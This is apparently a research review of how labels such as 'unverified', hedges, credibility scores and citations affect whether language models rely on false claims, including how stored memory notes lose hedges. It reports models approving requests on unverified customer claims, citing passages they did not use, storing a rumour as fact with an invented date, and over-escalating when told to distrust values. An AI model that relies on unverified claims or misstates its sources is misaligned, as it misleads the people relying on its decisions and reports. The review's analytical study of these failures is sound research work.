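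Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that a label can change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. Across 40 model versions, an answer scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt credited it to the model itself instead of to another model. In the matched cases, the models corrected every wrong answer under either label. Those errors were evidently easy to spot, so the label might have made a difference with harder ones.

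Their navigation tests are less reassuring. On two small grid maps, models reached the goal in 78.8% of attempts with helpful directions and in 3.8% with misleading ones. A model that can't see the whole route has good reason to follow directions, so Satla and Nagaraj also used 96 maps on which the model could see everything, including the rewards. Compared with no advice, misleading directions still lowered Command A's success rate by about 19 percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini's by about 14. The maps gave both models evidence against the advice, much as the sources' records were available to Qwen3.8.

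## Does marking a statement "unverified" stop a model relying on it?

A source label leaves the model to judge how reliable the source is. A status label such as "unverified" supplies that judgement, so it should be easier to use. It could also prevent many errors, because models often accept false statements that carry no warning. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models false statements alongside questions they could answer correctly on their own. When nothing marked the statement as doubtful, the models switched to the wrong answer it supported 75.38% of the time.

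### One wrong value, presented in three ways

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested status labels on values that an AI agent had supposedly stored earlier. Each value was wrong, and the models couldn't recalculate it because the work behind it was gone. In the simplest task, a model had to give an answer that it had apparently reached before. In another, it approved or denied expenses against a project's remaining budget, or escalated the request if it couldn't reliably determine the budget. The stored budget was too high, so a model that relied on it would approve expenses the project couldn't afford.

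Five models saw each value in three forms. In the budget task, the flat form gave only the figure. The tagged form added, in brackets, that the figure came from an earlier record, that the ledger entries behind it no longer existed and that nobody had ever reconciled it. The third form instead added a warning that the figure was known to be unreliable, with an instruction to the agent not to trust it and to escalate any decision that depended on it.

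The table shows how often each model gave the wrong stored answer (out of 16 cases) or made a wrong expense decision (out of 15 scenarios).

| Model | Answer: flat | Answer: tagged | Answer: told to distrust | Budget: flat | Budget: tagged | Budget: told to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 38% | 0% | 67% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 67% | 19% | 0% |
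| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 81% | 0% | 66% | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 44% | 0% | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 63% | 0% |

The tag's effect varied by model and task, although Kwon's abstract says that models ignore it. Sonnet gave the wrong stored answer in all 16 cases when the prompt stated it flatly, and in 6 when the prompt added the tag. For Llama, the number fell from 16 to 13. In the budget task, the tag removed nearly all of Sonnet's errors and about half of Llama's, but had no effect on GPT-4o mini's. The tag eliminated Qwen's errors on single answers but made almost no difference to its budget decisions.

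The tag had no effect on any model in a third task, which was to keep a running total. A wrong subtotal made all five later totals wrong, with or without the tag. This isn't very surprising, because the models only had to add to the subtotal, not judge whether it was correct.

The instruction to distrust the value worked almost everywhere. Kwon attributes this to the procedure the instruction gives the agent. But the instruction also describes the value as "known to be unreliable", while the tag only marks it as unchecked. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the stronger wording.

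### Doubt inside the sentence

A writer can also express doubt within the statement itself, with a hedge such as "probably". Kwon tested this with an access-control agent, which compares a person's clearance with what a request requires. The levels run from viewer through editor and admin to owner. The prompt claimed that a user called Alice was an admin, although she was only a viewer, and the wording of the claim varied. These are the shares of requests that the models wrongly granted:

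| Wording of the false claim | Sonnet | Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
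| Separate tag (another run, 77% when flat) | 18% | 33% | 77% | 77% | 71% |

Naming a source had little effect by itself. Only Haiku became clearly more cautious when the claim came from "a user", but all five models stopped granting the requests when the user "thinks" that Alice is an admin. Both versions name the same source, so the models were responding to the verb, which works as a status label.

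Kwon concludes more broadly that models respond to confident phrasing and not to the source. The evidence is weaker for authoritative sources. Attributing the claim to "the system of record" also produced wrong grants on 81% of requests, but the flat claim had already reached that ceiling, so the test couldn't show whether a good source makes models rely on a claim more. The prompt also contained only one claim, and Schuster and colleagues found that models favour an official source when it competes with a weaker one.

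"Reportedly" was the weakest hedge and had no effect on four of the five models. Kwon read the explanations that three models gave for their decisions and found that GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt in 19 grants each. Sonnet raised the problem in 18 of its 19 grants but still approved the requests. In one case, it pointed out that the clearance came from memory and not from a verified source. Models in the causal-reasoning tests similarly named a mistake and then ignored it.

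Newer models did better on some of these wordings. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.4 mini wrongly granted any requests when the claim used "probably", "may" or "might". Across three kinds of hearsay ("reportedly", "someone said" and "rumor has it"), GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests and GPT-5.4 mini 41%.

When Kwon reversed the error, so that Alice was an admin but the prompt said without hedging that she was a viewer, all three models in the test wrongly denied every request, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes. Adding "probably" stopped the wrong denials in Sonnet and Llama, but not in GPT-4o mini.

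Kwon argues that a separate tag is weak because it leaves the confident sentence beside it intact. The doubt should therefore go into the claim itself, as in "Alice is probably an admin". The last two rows of the table fit this explanation well. The tag had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen, but neither model granted any request when the sentence itself described the clearance as recorded but never verified.

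But the wordings don't carry over reliably from one task to another. In a second version of the budget task, a figure stated without a hedge led every model to approve 38% of the requests wrongly. "A user thinks", which had eliminated errors in the access task, left GPT-4o mini and Llama at 38%. Describing the figure as never reconciled brought GPT-4o mini down to zero, although a tag with much the same words had not helped it in the first budget task. The effect of a hedge can also differ between models. "I heard" stopped all of Sonnet's wrong grants and none of Llama's. Anyone relying on a particular wording would have to test it on the model and task they plan to use.

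A hedge also has to reach the model in the first place, and software that condenses notes for storage may remove it.

### The cost of distrust

A model that escalated every request would have made no errors in the budget task or in the tests that overstated Alice's clearance. Kwon therefore repeated the access task with the correct clearance in the prompt, which made escalation unnecessary.

Every model decided every request correctly when given the flat statement, and escalated every request when told to distrust it. With the tag, Haiku escalated 74% of the requests, Sonnet 42%, Llama 19%, GPT-4o mini 14% and Qwen none. The tag prevented none of GPT-4o mini's wrong grants but stopped it from making some correct ones.

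It was reasonable for the models to escalate every decision, because the instruction was to escalate any decision that depended on the stored value, and all of them did. A person with the same instruction and no other information would do the same.

Still, if every stored value carried the distrust instruction, an agent whose values were mostly right could give up many good decisions to avoid a few bad ones. A label can help a model trust values selectively only if it appears more often on bad values than on good ones, or if the model has another way to tell them apart.

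### Something to check against

Kwon then added an entry from an identity directory to the prompt, described the entry as authoritative, warned that the stored memory might be unreliable and told the agent to check the memory against the directory. With this prompt, Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama made every decision correctly and escalated nothing. They followed the directory even when the stored clearance was given without qualification, so the improvement came from the second source and not from the warning.

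This was an easy version of the problem. The directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative, so the models never had to work out which of two conflicting records to believe. Kwon acknowledges that the result doesn't show what would happen if the directory were also out of date.

*GeoContext* (2026) found a similar limit with pictures. Models had to work out where a photograph was taken, given a location hint that could be wrong. A warning about this reduced how often they repeated the hint, from 18.7% to 12.6% when the image was legible and from 29.4% to 21.0% when it wasn't. But trusting the hint less can only improve an answer if the picture provides better evidence, and an illegible one doesn't.

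One independent researcher built all of Kwon's scenarios by hand, and most of the models are now old. The settings made each model's output repeatable, so the percentages are exact for these scenarios but don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Hu (2026) also independently found variation between models in *Silence Is Endorsement*, which tested an "UNVERIFIED" tag on 11 models that check whether an action is authorised. Some heeded the tag, others ignored it, and it could also make a model reject legitimate requests.

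### Newer models and customers' claims

*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model received written criteria, a verified fact sheet and a customer's note labelled as the customer's own words and "not a verified fact". Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, drafted the requests. The researchers kept 130 that the tested models should deny because the fact sheet lacked one required item, such as a receipt.

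When the model denied a request, the customer replied with a statement that addressed the reason for the denial. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied a claim for a broken stand mixer because there was no proof of ownership. The customer replied that a copy of the receipt was attached. Nothing was attached, and the reply had the same "not a verified fact" label, but the model approved the claim because the customer "has now supplied a store receipt".

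The researchers then added a general instruction to the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model. They told the model to treat anything the customer wrote as an unverified claim, never as fact, and to base its decision only on the fact sheet. The table shows how often the models wrongly approved a request after the customer's reply.

| Model | Reasoning | Label only | Label and instruction |
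|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | on | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | off | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Mini | off | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Mini | on | 95.3% | 40.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the study, made no wrong approvals with the label alone, though it had helped select the test cases, which may have slightly improved its result. The label alone wasn't enough for the other models, but adding an instruction about what to do with unverified claims helped a great deal. Yao and colleagues always included the label, so their experiment can't show how many errors it prevented.

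The instruction was also less reliable than the table suggests. In another version, a scripted reply first promised the customer that the reviewer would consider any additional information. DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 45.3% of the requests with the instruction, compared with 91.5% without it.

The instruction reduced correct approvals much less than in Kwon's access task. When the fact sheet confirmed the missing item, the instruction changed approvals by at most 3.4 percentage points for every model except Haiku. Haiku's correct approvals fell from 86.2% to 76.7% without reasoning and from 93.1% to 86.2% with it. This fits Kwon's second-source result, since a model that disregarded the customer could still decide from the fact sheet.

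### Ordinary questions

On general knowledge or reasoning questions, a model can use its own knowledge or reasoning as the second source. Omar and colleagues' work on medical cautions did not show whether a warning also makes a model doubt correct information. Two studies tested this on ordinary questions, but both used a general warning about the context instead of labelling individual statements.

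In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions on common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement, then vote. When all three copies had read a false passage, accuracy fell by 14 to 47 percentage points. The researchers also tested adding a sentence to warn the models that any extra information might be wrong and instruct them to check it against their own knowledge and the task. This raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points, recovering part of the loss.

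When the passage was true, or there was no passage, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with fewer than 200 questions per task, the test could have missed a small drop in accuracy. Becker and colleagues used only false passages that two of the three tested models had judged to be misleading, which makes both the accuracy lost to false passages and the amount a warning could recover larger than usual.

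Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested models on a larger set of 1,000 questions, asking each one without a hint, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. Misleading hints made even recent models less accurate. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% without a hint to 86.1% with a misleading one, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 96.0% to 84.7%.

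GPT-5.5's error rate seemed to depend on where the misleading hint appeared to come from. Of the questions it could answer by itself, it got 25.5% wrong when the hint looked like a retrieved document, 2.6% when it looked like a forum post and none when it was a user's belief. The questions differed for each kind of hint, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Kwon's result doesn't prove models never respond to sources.

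The researchers tried several remedies on two small models. In one, they warned the model that outside context might be unreliable and told it to solve the task independently in case of conflict. In two others, they trained the model to prefer a correct response over the wrong one it had given after a misleading hint. One of these used only prompts with misleading hints, and the other used all four kinds of prompt equally.

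| Model and remedy | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| With a warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Trained on all four kinds | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| With a warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| Trained on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
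| Trained on all four kinds | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |

Sun and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy with the warning as a sign that the models had begun to discount all context. The results don't support this very well. A correct hint improved Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points without the warning and 3.7 points with it, and Llama's by 9.0 and 8.2 points. With the warning, the models still used correct hints about as much as before, and their accuracy fell slightly even on questions without a hint.

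On this test, a simple warning came close to producing selective trust. The models could solve most of the questions themselves, so they could check the hint in a way Kwon's agents couldn't.

Training Llama only on misleading hints produced a much clearer case of indiscriminate distrust. The model then answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with no hint, but only 56.4% when the hint gave the right answer. Training on all four kinds of prompt avoided this and protected the model almost as well against misleading hints.

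## Do labelled documents make answers less fabricated?

The tests of status labels mostly measured whether a model relied on one doubtful value or hint. Real answers often draw on several documents, and a model can ignore every unreliable one and still add details that none of them contains. Testing whether labels reduce this kind of fabrication requires giving a model the same documents with and without labels and counting the invented details in its answers. An early study of tagged text counted invented web addresses but didn't test the same text without tags. Several later studies compare labelled with unlabelled documents, but they mostly count correct answers rather than invented details.

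### Tagged text

In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) put a tag such as "(source 3626)" after every sentence of the text they gave a model. The four-digit numbers were random, so they didn't show where a sentence came from or how reliable it was. They were useful for checking answers because a model can't guess a random number, so if 3626 appears in an answer, the model must have copied it from the text.

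The team wrote questions on six topics summarised from Wikipedia, such as chess and France, and on a book by Feldman that was too recent to be in any training data. They put the questions to seven OpenAI models and ended each prompt with a request for details and sources. In 1,715 prompts with no text supplied, the models gave 2,445 web addresses, and 1,605 failed to load. In the same number of prompts with tagged text, the models gave 48 addresses, and 36 failed to load.

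The abstract reports that tags eliminated hallucinations with 98.88% effectiveness. The body of the paper gives 99.88%, which matches the fall it describes, from 1,605 errors to 2. But these are different kinds of error. The 1,605 are failed web addresses, while the other two are an answer that contained no tag and an answer that listed tags from an unrelated text. In the second case, GPT-4 was given a text about continents and asked how the queen moves in chess, and it correctly replied that the text didn't cover this. If only failed addresses are counted, the fall is from 1,605 to 36, or 97.8%. The models gave far fewer addresses with tags, but 75% of those failed, compared with 66% without tags.

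Even the 97.8% can't be credited to the tags, because no prompt included the text without them. In 1,470 of the 1,715 prompts, the text was about a different topic from the question, and the models mostly just pointed this out, which doesn't require a web address. The prompts without text asked for sources without supplying any, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that this encourages fabrication. The tags may have helped by giving the models something real to cite, but this design can't show whether they did.

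A matching tag is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Feldman and his co-authors counted an answer as correct if it contained at least one tag from the text, whether or not the tagged sentence supported the answer. When they told a model to ignore the text and write a poem about kittens, it put source tags on the lines of the poem. They acknowledge that tags can't prevent errors if the text is false.

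### Grading documents by credibility

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, used labels that carry a judgement. In their method, credibility-aware generation, each document has a prefix that marks its credibility as high, medium or low. With these levels numbered 3, 2 and 1, the label is

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/t⌋, 1), S)

- R is the document's relevance to the question, from a search program's score.
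- T is the document's age, and t is how long news on the question stays current, which a language model estimates. The brackets mean rounding down.
- S is the reliability of the source.

A news story that closely matches the question starts at 3. If news on that question stays current for a month and the story is two and a half months old, the story drops two levels to 1. A recent, relevant story from an unreliable source also gets 1, because the formula takes the lower of the two values.

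The documents for general questions have no dates or named sources, so their labels depend on relevance alone. "Low credibility" then means that a passage is probably off topic, not that it is doubtful. Only one of the seven test sets involves deliberate misinformation. Its multiple-choice questions come from news quizzes, and each is paired with a real story and several fake ones that support a wrong option. The fake stories always have the lowest source rating, so the labels reliably mark them as low credibility.

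The table shows the percentage of these quiz questions that models answered correctly as the share of fake stories rose. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

| Model | Documents | 50% fake | 67% fake | 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | unlabelled | 34.0% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | labelled | 60.4% | 58.8% | 40.8% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | unlabelled | 26.3% | 26.7% | 20.4% |
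| LLaMA-2 13B | labelled | 32.5% | 31.0% | 22.7% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, trained to use labels | labelled | 52.9% | 52.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | unlabelled | 39.2% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B | labelled | 51.5% | 40.2% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use labels | labelled | 67.9% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

When two-thirds of the stories were fake, ChatGPT's accuracy on these questions more than doubled with labels. The labelled prompt also explained the credibility scores and asked the model to use them, so the gain comes from the labels and the instructions together. Pan and colleagues' conclusion that even ChatGPT has limited sensitivity to credibility labels is too harsh for these questions. It fits the general questions better, such as the multi-step MuSiQue questions, where ChatGPT scored 19.4% without labels and 18.2% with them.

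When the researchers replaced the three levels with finer scores from 0 to 9, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons. All six untrained models did better on questions about recent events when low-rated documents were removed rather than labelled, but worse on the quiz with fake news.

### Training a model to use the grades

To create the training examples, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took each document's credibility into account. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations. The trained models were more accurate than the untrained ones and lost less accuracy as the share of fake stories rose. When both versions of Mistral were given labels, the trained version's lead over the untrained one grew from 16 percentage points to 30.

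The paper doesn't report how the trained models perform on unlabelled documents, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the labels. The models had also learned to explain their reasoning before answering, which might help by itself. When the researchers prompted ordinary ChatGPT to analyse each document's content and credibility, its accuracy on questions about recent events rose from 67.3% to 80.6%, close to the trained 7B LLaMA's 82.6%. On the news quiz with half the stories fake, the 7B LLaMA trained to use labels scored 47.3%, compared with 46.3% for another 7B LLaMA trained on the plain answers without labels.

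The labels' accuracy matters a lot. The trained 7B LLaMA answered 34.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly with labels from the search program, and 62.6% when the researchers gave the "high" label to exactly the passages that contained the supporting evidence. Such perfect labels reveal where the answer is, so an ordinary system is unlikely to reach 62.6%.

An answer counts as correct in these scores if it contains the right words, whatever else it contains, so none of them measures fabrication. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers, labels raised LLaMA-2 70B's score from 31.6% to 49.2%, but its average answer also grew from 16 to 50 words. A longer answer is more likely to include the right words, but it also has more room for invented details.

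### The same documents with correct scores

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, provide a cleaner comparison. They gave three models four documents retrieved from Wikipedia and one that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. In one condition the prompt also gave every document's credibility score, which was 10 for the retrieved documents and 1 for the false one. These are the percentages of correct answers on the trivia questions:

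| Model | No documents | Four retrieved | False one added, no scores | False one added, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 28.0% | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.4% | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% |

One false document among five cut accuracy by more than 27 points in every model. Attaching correct scores to the documents recovered most of the loss in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen, and it made Llama 2 slightly worse. The pattern was similar on a second set of questions, except that the scores made little difference to Llama 2. On the trivia questions, all three models did worse with the scored documents than with no documents, by margins ranging from slight to large.

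Deng and colleagues' own method reduces the attention that selected parts of the network give to low-scoring documents, so the model doesn't have to interpret the scores. With these scores, the method cut those parts' attention to the false document to zero, and accuracy rose to between 52.9% and 64.4%, close to the level without the false document. The scores therefore contained enough information, but the untrained models mostly failed to use it when it was written in the prompt. This experiment also measured only correct answers.

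*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from putting documents' scores in the prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, one false document cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 19.3%. Correct scores raised it to 48.4%, and scores estimated by another model raised it to 38.5%. However, removing the low-scoring documents gave almost the same accuracy as labelling them with estimated scores. Across three models and three sets of questions, the two accuracies were identical to two decimal places in six of the nine cases and within 0.2 points in the rest. Such close matches would be unlikely if the models had read the doubtful documents in one condition and not in the other, so these gains are weak evidence that the labels themselves worked.

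### Estimating credibility automatically

Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which documents deserve a 10. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from how well the documents agree with one another. Their method turns each document into a point in space, so that documents with similar meanings lie close together, and assumes that there is a hidden "true" document somewhere among them. For any three documents, the expected squared distance from document i to the true one is

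dᵢ = (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)/2

where δᵢⱼ is the expected squared distance between documents i and j. The credibility score is 1/dᵢ. Suppose the squared distances are 3 between documents A and B, 7 between A and C, and 8 between B and C. Then A is at a squared distance of (3 + 7 − 8)/2 = 1 from the truth, B at 2 and C at 6. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and about 0.17, so C, the odd one out, gets the least credit.

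The method judges credibility by agreement, so if more than half the documents repeat the same falsehood, it can rate them as the most credible, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge. In the extreme case, two of three documents are exact copies of a rumour. The distance between them is zero, so the formula calculates that both are at zero distance from the truth. Schuster and colleagues found that models already give too much weight to repeated text, and labels produced this way would reinforce that mistake.

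For models whose internals are inaccessible, CrEst scores the documents in several ways, prompts the model once with each set of scores, and picks the answer most similar to the others. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 2 to 7 points on all four sets of short questions. Gemma 7B gained 31 points on one set but lost 4 on another. The baseline model saw the same documents without labels but answered only once, so the gains may come from the labels, from choosing among several answers, or from both.

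CrEst's tests on ASQA also scored how well the answers' citations matched the documents. This score is closer to a measure of unsupported content than accuracy is, and it didn't always improve when accuracy did. With CrEst, Gemma's accuracy rose from 26.2% to 58.6% while its citation score fell from 23.4 to 15.7.

In *ConflictScore*, trust ratings barely improved a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. The model (gpt-oss-20b) scored 82.60% at first, and 85.03% after it checked which documents supported or contradicted its claims and answered again. Adding the trust ratings raised the score to 85.19%, about one more correct answer in every 600 questions. That gain could easily be chance, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model invents less when it writes freely.

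One of the paper's examples suggests why the ratings might have added so little. A model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, and it first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It then checked its claims against the documents and changed its answer, because several documents that looked authoritative said chewing gum was illegal too.

### Do citations reflect what the model used?

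Many systems number the retrieved passages and require the model to cite a number after each sentence. The numbers label the passages accurately, but the model may still cite one for a statement it produced from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the statement also depended on the passage. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this post-rationalisation.

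*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models answer from parametric knowledge when they have been given passages. For example, if a model had answered 1982 and the passages contained that year, the researchers might replace it with 1955 throughout, including in titles, and ask again. A model that still answers 1982 must be using its parametric knowledge. The six models tested did this in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear outcome. The models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89–100% of these answers, about as often as for answers that did come from the passages.

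The table divides the clear cases for three of the models according to their response to the changed value.

| Model | Repeated the false value | Repeated it but objected | Gave the original value | Original-value answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | under 1% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53% | 33% | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 1% | 16% | 94% |

Abbas and colleagues count the original-value answers as failures because the citation misstates where the answer came from. But those answers didn't repeat the passage's error, while the faithful citations in the first column support false dates. Requiring models to cite passages didn't stop them from repeating the errors in those passages. Qwen2.5 14B's objections are the most useful response for a reader because they give both the passage's value and the model's own. Smaller Qwen models almost never produced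 such objections.

The exact rates depend on the method. Qwen2.5 14B answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when the researchers changed dates by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they changed them by more than a century. The researchers also didn't test a version without numbered passages, so the experiment can't show whether asking for citations made models use the documents more.

Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at finding answers the model gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees. That is a good explanation in ordinary use, but in their experiment part of the failure lies with the checking software. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the cited passages contained the value in the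 answer, and a checker that compared the dates would have caught the mismatch.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. The model first answered a question from five numbered passages. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

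Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The original passage was still there every time. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. The test could have detected a change of about seven points in either direction, so a large improvement from this training is unlikely.

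These citations may not all have been unfaithful. The cartoon passage contained part of the answer after the researchers edited it, so a model might reasonably cite it based on its content. The test does show that a few matching words can affect the choice of citation more than a passage's subject does. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found a possible mechanism by altering the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The components that control whether the model adds a citation rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in the passage and the answer.

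### Does requiring citations reduce fabrication?

A few studies measure unsupported content. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained models on conversations with cited answers, and an automatic check found that the hallucination rate of two Flan-T5 models fell to 0.0%. But Llama 3.2 1B also reached 0.0% in English without producing any citations. It had learned to avoid specific factual claims, so it had little to fabricate, but its answers were also of little use to readers. A low hallucination rate after citation training therefore doesn't by itself show that a model relies on its sources.

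Rewarding citations alone can also make answers worse. *GenProve* (2026) trained a model with one reward for linking sentences to the right evidence and another for matching a reference answer. Without the second reward, the links remained good but the answers matched the reference less closely.

In *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025), models that cited more reliably when answering questions about software also hallucinated less, with a correlation of −0.72. The study compared only six models, and better models may simply do both. When a model gave no citation, the system added the highest-ranked piece of code as one. Every answer therefore had a citation, but some cited code that the model may not have used.

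The clearest comparison of inputs with and without labels concerns citations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. It reports that adding either kind of citation raised the average hallucination rate in all seven. In some conditions, however, fabricated citations lowered the rate in three models, including Claude (by 6.5 points) and Llama (by 13.9), possibly because they prompted closer scrutiny of the claim.

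## Do labels survive when text is summarised and stored?

In the experiments on labelled documents, researchers put the labels directly in the prompt. An assistant that works with someone for weeks often reads stored notes instead, and a model may have summarised those notes several times and dropped the labels.

### From a remark to a stored fact

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I think the deadline moved to May." Assistants store such remarks in different ways, but a typical sequence is:

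1. After the conversation, the software has a model extract anything worth remembering. The model writes "User thinks the deadline moved to May."
2. As notes pile up, the software has a model merge and shorten them. This one becomes "The deadline is in May."
3. Weeks later, the user asks when to book the printers. The software finds the note and adds it to the context, and the model plans around May.

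The stored note no longer shows who made the claim, that they were unsure, or that there was an earlier date. If the user was wrong, the model carries the error forward with no reason to check it. A search for fabrications wouldn't find the error, because the note contains no invented detail.

Developers compress notes because long contexts are expensive. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) points out that they tune memory systems for accuracy, speed and token count, none of which penalises the loss of a hedge. A model asked for the month of a deadline will answer "May" whether or not the note keeps its hedge, and the note without it costs less to process.

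The model writing a note also can't know what later questions will require. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this limit with a standard result from information theory:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

A note summarising a conversation can't contain more information about the answer to a later question than the conversation did. If "I think" was the only sign of doubt in the conversation and the note leaves it out, no later model can recover that doubt from the note.

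### Losses in stored notes

Kwon examined notes that would mislead a later reader. Of 20 such notes from conversations built to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or another limit on the claim. Only 2 of the 29 misleading notes from business emails had lost one. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred, so preserving every label would have prevented few of the email errors. For example, one note recorded that Lynn works with Steve in logistics, when the email had only asked them whether logistics could build a report. The samples are small, and when Kwon classified 40 of the email notes a second time, only 28 classifications stayed the same.

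The loss also occurs in existing software. Kwon gave ten pieces of hearsay to mem0, a memory system for AI agents, and it stored eight notes. An automatic checker flagged five of them for losing some of the original status, though about a quarter of its flags on real notes are false alarms. In one case, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which states the rumour as fact and includes a date the model made up.

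Having another model review the notes doesn't reliably catch misleading ones. Kwon showed models each note with its source and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50% of the 20 misleading notes and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30%. They often passed the others because the notes preserved the core fact.

Telling the fact-extraction model to keep tentative wording reduced wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% in Kwon's access-control scenario, although the model still removed some hedges.

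### A labelled field or an aside

Kwon also tried having a model restore whatever a note had lost. The model changed 8 of 10 notes, but it usually put the missing status in brackets, and the next compression removed it again. A few notes happened to have the status on a labelled line, and most of those kept it.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this difference with 60 claims on subjects such as medicine, news and scheduling. Each claim had two versions that gave the same source and degree of certainty, one in labelled fields and the other in a bracketed aside. Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 compressed each version together with seven unrelated notes, to a total of 25 or 12 words. The same model then read only the compressed text, without being told which version it came from, and reported whether the claim appeared as established fact, appeared with a qualification, or was missing.

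On Haiku, the status survived in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with asides. On Sonnet, it survived in 56.1% with fields and 40.8% with asides. Fields did better than asides on 37 claims and worse on 2 on Haiku, and better on 30 and worse on 8 on Sonnet, so a few claims whose wording happened to favour fields can't explain the difference.

On Haiku, the fields reduced the share of claims that became plain facts from 22% to 14%, and the share that disappeared from 63% to 55%. Sonnet dropped about a third of the claims in either format, so nearly all of its improvement came from turning fewer claims into plain facts. This is the more useful change for an agent, which may ask about a missing note but probably won't question a false one.

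Even the longer limit allows only about three words per note. The effect was small when the limits were looser. Both models come from one company and are no longer current, and Kwon wrote all the claims.

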